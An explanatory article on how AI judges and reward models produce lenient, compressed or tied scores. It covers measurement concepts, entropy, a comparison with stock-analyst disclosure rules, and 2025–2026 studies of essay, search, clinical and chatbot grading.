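# Can disclosure rules fix compressed, inflated scores from AI judges and raters?

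## What does it mean for an AI judge's scores to be inflated or compressed?

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks, or passes and fails the output of another model or a person. Organisations use AI judges to grade student essays, search results and job applications, and AI developers use them to grade other models' answers, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. The scores often bunch in a narrow part of the scale, in many settings near the top, so a mediocre answer and a good one may both get 8 out of 10. People tend to call such scores "inflated", but the word covers several faults, some much easier to correct afterwards than others.

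A reward model is similar to an AI judge. It learns from people's choices between answers to give any answer a single score, and developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying the behaviour of such evaluators, notes that an AI judge follows instructions in its prompt, whereas a reward model gets its criteria from its training data and usually gives no explanation.

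Benchmarks use AI judges' scores to compare models, and developers use them as rewards in training, as Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Teams that assemble training data often have a judge score every candidate example and keep the top fraction, a practice that Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) examined in *The Format is the Filter*. A chatbot can generate several answers to one question, score them all and show the user the best, which engineers call best-of-N selection. The effect of a scoring error depends on the use. An error that adds two points to every score doesn't change which of four answers ranks highest, but it could pass a failing student.

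### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A pointwise score rates one item on its own, say 4 out of 5. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two items and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Pairwise comparison is little help when someone needs an absolute verdict, such as a grade for a single essay. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of AI judges on students' mathematics, lists reward modelling, rubric-based grading and feedback to learners among the uses that depend on pointwise scores.

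Pairwise comparison distinguishes answers of similar quality better than scoring each one alone. *PersEvalBench* (2026) used 403 pairs of responses in which only one response made appropriate use of a user's history. When five AI judges scored each response alone from 1 to 5, they gave the appropriate one a higher score in 63.0% of pairs and tied the two in 35.9%. When they saw both responses together, they chose the appropriate one 89.0% of the time.

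Pairwise comparison produces fewer ties than pointwise scoring, but it is more sensitive to style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote losing answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, which flipped about 35% of pairwise choices and 9% of pointwise ones. In another test, they gave four judges pairs of answers designed to be equal in quality. The pointwise scores matched in 85% to 93% of cases, as they should have, while the pairwise verdict was a tie in only 2% to 7%. A tie is therefore a fault only when the answers differ in quality.

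### Leniency, compression and pooling

Inflation in its plain sense is leniency, the mean difference between a judge's scores and a reference standard, usually the scores that human experts gave the same items. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) defines leniency this way, and Rao and Callison-Burch call the same quantity the offset. A positive difference means the judge is lenient, and a negative difference means it is severe.

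An AI judge's scores are compressed when they spread less than the quality of the items they describe. Compression can be measured by fitting a straight line that predicts the judge's score from a reference score on the same scale. If the slope is 1, an answer that is one point better gets a score one point higher, on average. If the slope is below 1, the judge's score rises by less than one point, so the scores are compressed.

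Pooling means giving the same score to items of different quality. An example with three imaginary judges and four answers shows how the faults differ. The answers have a true quality q of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale. Judge A adds 2 to the true quality, Judge B reports 7 + 0.2q, and Judge C rounds B's scores to whole numbers.

| True quality | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
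| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 8.2 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 8.6 | 9 |
| Leniency | +2 | +3 | +3 |
| Slope | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Judge A is lenient and nothing else. Anyone who knows the rule can subtract 2 and recover the true quality, and someone who doesn't know it can still rank the four answers correctly. (There is a catch at the top. An answer of quality 9 would need an 11, and if the scale stops at 10 it gets the same score as the answer of quality 8. Enough leniency on a bounded scale turns into pooling.)

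Judge B is lenient, and its scores are compressed. In principle, they are just as easy to correct by subtracting 7 and multiplying by 5. But compression does harm when scores contain random error, because the multiplication enlarges that error fivefold too. Neighbouring answers are only 0.4 points apart on Judge B's scale. If each score carries a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, Judge B will put two neighbours in the wrong order about 29% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for Judge A with the same error.

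No formula can recover true quality from Judge C's scores, because the answers of quality 4 and 6 both received an 8. The usual summary statistics give little warning of this. Judge C's slope is slightly higher than Judge B's, and its correlation with true quality is still 0.95. Finding this pooling requires counting ties. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) computed agreement with known preferences twice, counting ties first as failures and then as successes. One Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scoring from 1 to 5, agreed in 50.1% of cases on the first count and 92.6% on the second, so it had tied more than 40% of the pairs.

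*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a real judge with a slope of 0.18, close to Judge B's 0.2. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored several answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and the slope compares answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 also resembled Judge C, since it used only about 20 distinct values and about two thirds of the pairs tied. Picking the top-scoring answer out of four captured 21.0% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one.

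Landesberg then tried to repair the scores of five judges with an order-preserving curve, the general form of "subtract 7 and multiply by 5". The scores' correlation with the reference rose by about 23% on average, but the quality of the selected answers barely changed, as expected, because such a curve cannot separate tied scores. Asking GPT-5 to compare 3,662 of the tied pairs side by side did work. It gave a definite verdict on 97.9% of them and reached 78.5% accuracy, so it could tell many of these answers apart even though its scores did not show the difference.

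*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes one way that different answers end up with the same score. Before a language model writes down a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Suppose it gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5 for one answer, and 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 3 for another. If it reports the most likely score, both answers get a 4, although their weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6. A reader of the published scores would need the probabilities to tell the two answers apart.

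Real judges' errors are less regular than those of A and B, even where the judges don't tie. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. With 100 human-marked essays as anchors, subtracting each judge's average offset cut the typical error from 191 points to 160, and fitting a straight line cut it to 154. Most of the error therefore came from disagreement with the human marks on particular essays, rather than from leniency or uniform compression. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge also helped little, because it removes random error but not bias.

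### What the reference can hide

All of these measures depend on the reference, and human marks contain errors too. Suppose a judge reports the true quality of the four answers exactly, but the human marks used as a reference have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The slope will be about 0.83, and the perfect judge will look compressed. This problem arose in Sunkavalli, where the twelve judges averaged 62 points above the human marks on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 below on the strongest fifth. That looks like severe compression, but noisy human marks alone would produce the same pattern. A second collection, of English essays, had two independent human raters, so Sunkavalli could sort the essays by one rater's marks and measure the judges against the other's. Compression was still clear on two of the four essay sets, but it was absent on the third and reversed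 on the fourth.

Scores can also be compressed without being lenient. A judge that reported 4 + 0.2q would have the same slope as Judge B and an average offset of zero. It would score poor answers too high and good ones too low. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), the judges rated answers to questions about images and erred in roughly this way.

Evaluations of AI judges most often report correlation, which doesn't measure leniency because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Sunkavalli's twelve judges all had correlations with the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average scores differed by up to 219 points, and all but one were harsher than the human markers. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) report in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* that rewording the rating scale also shifted the level of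 a model's scores, while often preserving the ranking.

### Informativeness and entropy

The informativeness of a rating is how much its reader can learn from it about the quality, or the later performance, of the thing rated. A related quantity, entropy, needs no reference at all, only the rating distribution, meaning the share of all a rater's ratings that falls in each category. If p_k is the share at level k, the entropy in bits is

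H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k.

One bit of entropy is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Judges A and B each use four different scores equally often, so their scores have 2 bits of entropy. Judge C gives one 7, two 8s and one 9, which has 1.5 bits. The half bit is lost because C gives the middle two answers the same score. A judge that passes everything has an entropy of zero. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests whether judges give the same verdict when the prompt is reworded, checked entropy because a judge that says yes to everything is perfectly consistent but useless. None of its 25 judges was close to that, as the lowest entropy was 0.881 bits.

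To make entropy easier to interpret, Gondara and colleagues convert it into the number of equally used levels that would give the same entropy. By this measure and a close variant of it, three AI judges scoring from 0 to 100 used the equivalent of only 7 to 12 levels. The judges put between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores on multiples of five.

Entropy sets only an upper limit on what a rating can convey, because it counts noise along with signal. In information theory the amount that a score S reveals about quality Q is

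I(S; Q) = H(S) − H(S | Q),

where the last term is the variation in scores that remains among items of the same quality. That term is never negative, so a reader can never learn more than H(S), and may learn much less. A judge that rolled a four-sided die would have 2 bits of entropy, as many as Judge A, and convey nothing.

Gondara and colleagues found a less extreme case in a tournament format, where the judge compared every pair of answers to a prompt and each answer's score was its average win probability. This format spread the scores far more than any other, the equivalent of 14 to 28 equally used levels, but its scores agreed least with the reference. This was partly because the schedule always showed the first-listed answer first. In prompts with four answers, one judge chose that answer 67.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position had no effect. A wide spread of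 scores is therefore weak evidence of a good judge, although a very narrow spread does prove that readers can't learn much from the scores.

The formula also assumes that the reader knows how to decode the scores. A score can be informative and still mislead a reader who doesn't. Judge A's ratings carry the full 2 bits, but a reader who takes its 8 at face value will overrate an answer of quality 6.

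### Why a raw reward has no zero

A scale from 1 to 10 has fixed end points. The most common kind of reward model has nothing of the sort. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one, and it assigns each answer a reward r so as to reproduce those choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical model of comparisons:

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

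If one answer has a reward of 1 and another a reward of 0, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the first will win 73% of the time. Rewards of 101 and 100 give the same 73%. Adding a constant to every reward changes no prediction, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so the training data can't determine the constant. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistics, states formally that the scores are not identifiable without an extra constraint. Fixing one item's score at zero would be such a constraint.

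With language models, each prompt can even have its own constant added to its rewards, because people compare answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that these shifts leave all the preference probabilities unchanged. A reward of 5 for an answer about tax law and 3 for a poem therefore doesn't show that the tax answer is better.

A raw reward of 7 can't be called inflated or deflated without a reference, such as a set of answers that people have also graded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step for applications that need a trustworthy level of confidence, such as safety filters. Compression still has some meaning for raw rewards, because the gap between two rewards corresponds to a win rate. If people prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, but the model's rewards for them differ by 1, which implies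 73%, the rewards are too close together. Outcome reward models learn from answers marked right or wrong and output a probability of correctness. Their scores do have an absolute level, so they can be lenient in the ordinary sense.

### The comparison with stock analysts

A sell-side analyst works for a broker or investment bank and publishes ratings on stocks, in the simplest version buy, hold or sell. Around 2000, US analysts' ratings were lopsided in much the same way as many AI scores today, with many buys and very few sells. In 2002, new rules required brokers to publish their rating distributions and use the labels in their plain meaning. The same concepts apply to these ratings as to AI scores. Three categories can convey at most 1.58 bits per rating, and a broker that rated 80% of its stocks buy, 18% hold and 2% sell (invented figures) would convey at most 0.82. A buy could mean that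 the analyst expects the stock to double or that it might just beat the market. Analysts have careers and employers, so the causes may well differ from those behind AI scores. The comparison is still useful because regulators imposed disclosure on a lopsided rating scale, and more than twenty years of ratings have followed. Researchers can also use the stocks' later returns to check whether the ratings became more informative or only looked more balanced.

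## How lenient and how compressed are AI judges in practice?

Whether an AI judge is lenient depends on the judge and on what it marks. In several measurements from 2025 and 2026, mostly on essays, AI judges were harsher than people, while in others they were more generous, for instance on search results. Compression is more consistent and appeared in most of the studies that could detect it, though not on every set of items.

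### Twelve judges on the same essays

The best evidence on leniency comes from Sunkavalli, who pre-registered the hypotheses and tests for the twelve-judge essay audit before collecting any data. Each judge marked all 977 Brazilian essays three times. On the scale from 0 to 1000, the judges' averages ranged from 30 points above the human marks (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below them (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6).

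People also differ in harshness, so Sunkavalli compared AI judges with human raters on four sets of English essays, 1,400 in total, each marked by two trained raters. Within each set, the two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient of eleven AI judges (the twelfth had become unavailable) differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will naturally span a wider range than two people, but after allowing for this, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters.

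The table shows six of the judges. The first two columns give the average difference from the human marks as a percentage of the scale, and the third gives the correlation with the human marks on the Brazilian essays.

| Judge | Brazilian essays | English essays | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | −19.1 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3 | −11.6 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B | −5.5 | −16.0 | 0.49 |
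| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7 | −31.4 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.7 | −17.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9 | −18.4 | 0.53 |

A model's leniency can change from one exam to another, so a correction that works for one may not suit the next. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge on the Brazilian essays, but it was about as harsh as the others on the English ones. Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest of twelve judges on the Brazilian essays and the sixth harshest of eleven on the English ones. Leniency can also change between versions of a model. Sonnet 4.6 marked the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched models between two exams could see scores fall sharply even if its students wrote just as well.

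Errors of this size matter most where there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Subtracting its average offset, estimated from 100 human-marked essays, cut that share to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed 16%.

The audit's evidence on compression is more mixed, since only two of the four English essay sets showed it clearly. On those two, all eleven judges' scores fell further below the human marks as the essays got better. Comparing the two human raters in the same way showed the opposite trend, so noise in the human marks can't explain the result. On another set, which consisted of long narratives, most judges spread their scores too far apart.

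### Harsh and compressed at once

Rao and Callison-Burch found both leniency and compression in AI judges' marks on 258 essays by school students learning English. Trained raters had marked each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, including grammar and vocabulary. The judges were inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, along with Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted mark and writes no explanation.

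All four models were more severe than the raters, scoring 0.54 to 1.04 levels lower on average. No model gave a score at the top of the scale (4 or 5) in more than 4.2% of cases, whereas individual raters did so in 25.4%.

The slopes, which would be 1 without compression or noise, ran from 0.29 for one way of querying Jev to 0.44 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Rao and Callison-Burch predicted one human rater's marks from the other's, they got a slope of 0.50, only a little higher than the judges' slopes. They warn that this comparison favors the judges, because the judges' slopes use the average of two ratings as the reference, and an average contains less noise than the single rating used for the human slope.

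A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the two raters make independent errors of equal size. A slope of 0.50 between them means that half the variation in one rater's marks reflects the essays and half is error. Averaging two ratings halves the error, so two thirds of the variation in the average reflects the essays:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 0.67.

If we ignore the rounding of averages to whole levels, a judge with no compression should therefore have a slope of about 0.67 against the average. Gemini's slope of 0.44 is about two thirds of that, and Jev's 0.29 is less than half.

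Severity was much easier to correct than compression. Adding one level to every mark raised Gemini's exact agreement with the human labels from 30% to 60%, compared with 51% for a human rater. Rao and Callison-Burch chose this shift using the same essays, which somewhat inflates the result. The shift did not change the slopes, except where marks hit the top of the scale.

The same four models also averaged below the human ratings on five of six other datasets, which included chatbot dialogues, assistants' replies and long answers to questions. Perplexity's Decider, a second decision model, was the exception among the judges. In its best setting, it agreed exactly with the human labels on the learner essays 51.0% of the time, almost matching the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why it did so much better.

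### Marks pulled towards the middle

AI judges can compress scores without being harsh overall. In the OpRaise study, Deborah Talmi of the University of Cambridge and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 undergraduate essays from three British universities. According to Zhang Mengran's article *AI与人* (2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the models marked essays that examiners had given 75 a few points lower on average, and essays given 50 a few points higher. Their marks were closest to the examiners' between 50 and 60. Some of this compression may again come from noise in the examiners' own marks, though the same pattern appeared at all three universities.

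Clinicians who screen for dementia ask patients to draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and score the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had several models score 597 of these drawings, about 100 for each correct score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5.

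Errors at the ends of a scale always point towards the middle, because no rater can score a drawing below 0 or above 5, so a fair test of GPT-5 compares it with another imperfect rater. Zhang and colleagues used an image-recognition model they had trained on scored drawings. That model erred towards the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5, and its slope was only about 0.05 higher. GPT-5's compression was therefore real but modest across the whole scale, and worst at the two ends.

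At the top of the scale, the problem looks more like pooling. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to give extreme scores, since GPT-5 did give some 5s. But if fours get a 5 slightly more often than fives do, the score can't help a clinician tell them apart. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples helped most at this end, raising the share of fives it scored correctly from 22% to 52%. The share of zeros it scored correctly rose only from 35% to 41%.

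Other models also scored harshly. Of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5, GPT-5.4 gave 55% a score of 3 or less, which counts as a sign of impairment. Claude 4 Sonnet did so for 69%, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 72% and GPT-5 for 19%.

### Scores that run too high

AI judges' scores bunch near the top of the scale on chatbot answers. Girrbach and colleagues had twelve models score pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, with one preferred and one rejected answer in each pair. On a scale from 1 to 10, the preferred answers often averaged above 8. Two judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Depending on the judge, 22.9% to 47.7% of pairs tied on this scale, and 42.5% to 69.0% tied on a scale from 1 to 5.

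With scores so close together, small random changes can reverse a ranking. Girrbach and colleagues asked each judge for ten scores per answer, and individual scores matched the judge's most frequent score only about 40% to 80% of the time.

These figures are good evidence of pooling, but they don't establish leniency. The reference contained preferences between answers but no absolute grades, and the worse of two answers can still deserve a 7.

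For search results, AI grades can be compared with human grades on the same absolute scale. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models that graded passages by their relevance to a search query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Compared with human assessors, the models overrated 45% to 67% of the passages and underrated only 5% to 12%. Their average grades were 0.46 to 0.90 points too high, a large error on a four-level scale.

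This is leniency by definition, but compression may explain part of it. The models mostly gave irrelevant passages middle grades and rarely gave them the top grade. A collection with many irrelevant passages will also make any error-prone judge look lenient, because a passage that deserves a 0 can only be overrated.

Yu and colleagues also had the models choose between two passages of different relevance, showing each pair in both orders. The models changed their choice when the order was reversed on 24% to 45% of pairs. When their choice stayed the same, it was correct 85% to 93% of the time. The models mainly had trouble telling the passages apart, and they seldom chose the less relevant one in both orders.

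Leniency was milder in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, where five judges graded 302 answers to questions about Egyptian and Iraqi culture and dialect. Native speakers wrote the rubrics, which awarded points for correct content and deducted points for errors. Compared with the human scores, Qwen Plus was too generous by 6.6 percentage points of the maximum score, Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.3 and Grok 4.3 by 2.0. GPT-5.4 was too harsh by 1.1 points. Grok 4.3's average leniency was low because many of its errors cancelled out, not because it graded accurately. Its scores differed from the human ones by an average of 13 points in either direction, more than any other judge's.

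The rubrics contribute to leniency because a judge that misses an error doesn't deduct points for it. The human scores are also an unreliable reference. Only one person graded each answer, and the Egyptian graders were more lenient than the Iraqi ones, so a difference of one or two points between AI and human scores means little. The judges also tended to undervalue subtle points in strong answers and give weak answers too much credit for superficial ones, which is the pattern compression produces.

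In contrast to Sunkavalli's result, researchers found that AI tools typically gave students' essays higher marks on average than human markers did, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026).

### False alarms at a school software company

A pass/fail judge can be too severe by failing good answers. MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, uses 21 such judges to check its products' output for specific faults, such as false claims or excessive praise. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms came to dominate the flags the company's analysts had to review. Over six months the judges returned 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second AI judge did not corroborate 94% of them. When a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the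 pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff spent time establishing that only the judge had changed.

You can't tell from a disagreement between two judges which one is right, and a flag that looks like a false alarm can be correct. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers based on source documents, some of which repeated a planted false claim. People reviewed 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though they avoided the planted claim. They found that none of the flags was actually a false alarm, and that 22 of the answers contained some other error.

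MagicSchool's team confirmed a far smaller share of its judges' flags, only 24 of the 4,002 raised on 2,482 test cases. The 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts in total, so they wrongly failed a case less than 8% of the time. Nearly all their flags were false alarms because real faults were so rare, not because the judges were extremely severe.

Rohlfs and colleagues then softened the rubrics, changed some of the models and, for most judges, counted a flag only if several repeated runs all failed the case. Flags fell from 4,002 to 88, of which 43 were correct. The judges also caught all 570 blatant faults in a set the team had created to check whether the judges had become too lenient.

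### Scores that are probabilities

Some reward models output a probability that an answer is correct, and a language model can produce something similar. Girrbach and colleagues asked judges whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. These scores clustered near 0 and 1. They tracked ratings from 1 to 5 less well than ordinary scores did, but were at least as accurate at picking the better of two answers.

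Probabilities can exaggerate differences that a ten-point scale would shrink. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests on chatbots' replies to health questions, the Decider was overconfident at both the high and low ends, and its probabilities differed from the actual pass rates by an average of about 15 percentage points, compared with 8 points on chemistry answers. In Yu and colleagues' yes-or-no version of the relevance task, every model's average confidence was above 95%, even in its wrong verdicts. None of these systems is a reward model trained on comparisons, which is the common kind, so the results apply to those models only by analogy.

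### Why leniency varies more than compression

A compressed judge can look lenient on one set of items and severe on another without changing how it scores. Suppose it reports a + bq for an item of true quality q, with b below 1. On a set of items whose average quality is m, its leniency is

a − (1 − b)m.

A judge that reports 4 + 0.2q for a true score of q scores 1.6 points too high on a set averaging 3 and 1.6 points too low on a set averaging 7. This may help explain why judges were generous to irrelevant search passages and harsh on the dialogue sets, where human raters gave mostly top marks. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a judge that uses fewer levels than the raters will look harsh on such sets.

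Compression can't explain all the differences in leniency. Sunkavalli's judges differed widely even on identical essays, and Gemini scored even the weakest group of learner essays 0.59 levels too low, and the strongest 1.09 levels too low. Judges therefore also differ in how leniently they score overall, and this changes with the material and the model version. Compression appears in scores for essays, clock drawings and, less certainly, search results, but not in two of Sunkavalli's four sets of English essays.

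### Why correlation hides both faults

Correlation doesn't detect leniency or compression, because it stays the same when you add a constant to every score or multiply every score by the same positive number. If a judge reports 4 + 0.2q, where q is true quality, its scores still correlate perfectly with q.

On Sunkavalli's long narrative essays, the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with one human rater's, higher than the 0.62 between the two humans. But all eleven judges scored the essays lower than the humans did, one of them by a quarter of the scale.

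*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) compares four judges on two collections of essays. In both collections, every judge ranked the essays much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.92. But the judges differed widely in how far apart they placed the essays. On control of sentences, one judge separated them about 2.6 times as far as another. GPT-5.4 mini was the most compressed of the four on most of the traits the judges had in common in the first collection, and on half of those in the second.

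Counting near misses as correct also hides compression. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the clock drawings, and the purpose-trained image model on 91%. But where humans had given a 0 or a 5, GPT-5's score was one point closer to the middle of the scale more than half the time.

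## Why do AI scores bunch together or drift upward?

Stock analysts around 2000 had a commercial reason to rate companies generously, because their employers wanted those companies' business. An AI judge gains nothing from a high score, so its bunched or rising scores need other explanations. Researchers have proposed several, with uneven evidence. The most intuitive explanation, that judges reproduce the politeness of human reviewers, has the least direct support. The best documented one applies only when developers train another model to get high scores from the judge, and it raises scores without any change in the judge.

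### Habits from human text

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of human writing. If harsh ratings are rare in that writing, the model may learn that ratings are usually 7 or 8, regardless of what is being rated. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes a "token bias", a tendency to favour words and numbers that appeared often in this early training. Another survey, *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), reports that models give most papers high scores and that in one study they never gave the lowest score. It attributes such biases to the training data. This explanation is plausible, but later stages of training could produce the same pattern, so the scores alone can't prove it.

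A more direct test is to ask a model for a number when there is nothing to rate. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) asked five small open models for random whole numbers within a rating scale. The models favoured some numbers over others, so the researchers adjusted each model's real ratings to offset these preferences. On summaries of news articles, this roughly halved the average squared error, from 2.15 to 1.02, although one Llama model accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. On the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the correction made little difference.

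AI judges favor certain numbers regardless of the text they are scoring, and this causes some of the error. These preferences may not come from human text. All five models had already gone through later training, and their preferences differed by model, task and scale, which is hard to explain by a single habit they all learned from human reviewers.

### Instruction and preference training

Developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant in later stages of training, often called alignment. They show it examples of instructions carried out well and reward the kinds of answer people prefer. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after alignment. The models rated translations, corrections of grammatical errors and the difficulty of words, mostly on a scale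 from 0 to 9. Their scores were fairly spread out before alignment but often clustered around 8 afterwards, even where human scores were distributed quite differently.

Sato and colleagues measured the clustering by kurtosis, which is high when most values sit close together and a few lie far away. On translations from English to German, the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.5. After alignment, Gemma's rose from 0.3 to 128 and Llama's from 2.5 to 21. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammar corrections, but in only 15 of the 28 on translations. In the translation comparisons, it rose for all seven language pairs with Gemma but for only one with Qwen.

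The comparison suggests that human text isn't the whole explanation, because the models had read the same text before alignment and bunched their scores less. But a raw text predictor is also bad at following instructions, so some of the wider spread may have been random. In 24 of the 28 translation comparisons, the scores agreed better with human scores after alignment, so an aligned model's bunched scores were usually more informative than the spread-out scores it gave before. These models are old and small by today's standards. Their developers don't disclose all their alignment data and methods, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training is responsible.

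### Why a cautious rater should compress

Some compression is correct. Suppose the true quality q of a set of answers is normally distributed with mean m and variance τ². The rater sees only a noisy signal s, which equals q plus a normally distributed error with variance σ². Bayes' rule then gives the best estimate of quality:

E[q | s] = m + w(s − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If the mean is 6 and both standard deviations are 2, w is 0.5. An answer that looks like a 10 should get an 8, because it is more often a good answer that the rater overestimated than an even better one that the rater underestimated. Similarly, an answer that looks like a 2 should get a 4. Pulling scores toward the mean this way halves the average squared error, from 4 to 2. It also gives them a slope of 0.5 against true quality, so they count as compressed.

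This kind of caution creates ties only once the rater rounds its scores, as with Judges B and C, and it doesn't cause leniency if the rater assumes the right mean. But a judge whose usual score is 8 will pull its scores towards 8 even when the answers average 5. With w at 0.5, its scores will be both compressed and too high, averaging 6.5.

Comparing a rater's scores with the true quality of the answers shows whether the rater is too cautious. If its caution is right, answers that receive an 8 will have an average true quality of 8. If they average 9, the rater has moved its scores too far toward the middle.

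It's unclear how much of real judges' compression comes from caution. Sato and colleagues found that scores with higher kurtosis tended to agree less with human scores (a correlation of −0.60), and they concluded that bunching harms accuracy. Poor accuracy could also cause bunching, since it makes sense for a judge that can't tell good translations from bad ones to stay near its usual score. Zhang and colleagues' clock drawings can't settle the question. A cautious rater pulls scores towards the average of the items, while a rater that avoids extremes pulls them towards the middle of the scale. The drawings were spread almost evenly over the scale, so the average and the middle were nearly the same.

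### Earlier scores in the prompt

People's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. An AI judge might do the same in a revision loop, where a model keeps rewriting a draft and the judge scores each version with the previous score still in its prompt.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight models on 20 texts that never changed. The models scored each text from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, it also called the text a revision. In a third, it added an attempt number and a randomly chosen earlier score below 4.

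Across 185,271 valid judgments, seven of the eight models scored lower in the third condition than in the first. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell most, by 0.71 points on average, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points, and Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change.

This effect lowers scores, so it can't explain upward drift. A high earlier score might raise the next one, but Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test any high scores because, in the workflow they had in mind, a text isn't scored again once it passes. The value of the earlier score probably doesn't explain the whole effect either. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when an earlier score was shown, and it made almost no difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summarisation task, the value did matter. Perhaps a record of failure is enough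 to lower a text's score, which would be sensible if the record were genuine.

On the summarisation task, telling the model to disregard earlier scores didn't shrink the drop, and asking it to reason step by step made the drop larger. Seeing an earlier verdict can also make a model less likely to correct mistakes. When GPT-4.1 rechecked marketing messages that another model had misclassified, it corrected 21.6% of the errors when it didn't see the wrong label and 11.3% when it did.

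Scores in revision loops do tend to rise, but for other reasons. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the first round of feedback raised the average score by 13 percentage points. Part of the overall increase came from rules that give a project zero for certain faults, so fixing a single fault could add a lot. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compared patent drafts that a model revised with and without the judge's report. In the faster of two settings, the average rose from 5.43 to 6.71 with the report and to 6.33 without it, so about 70% of the rise did not depend on knowing what the judge had criticised. The rest could be real improvement or adaptation to the judge's preferences, and the paper warns against assuming that professionals would see equal gains.

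### Long lists of rules

A judge often has to check an answer against many rules at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 exchanges between users and AI assistants, along with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. The judges applied the rules both one at a time and all together.

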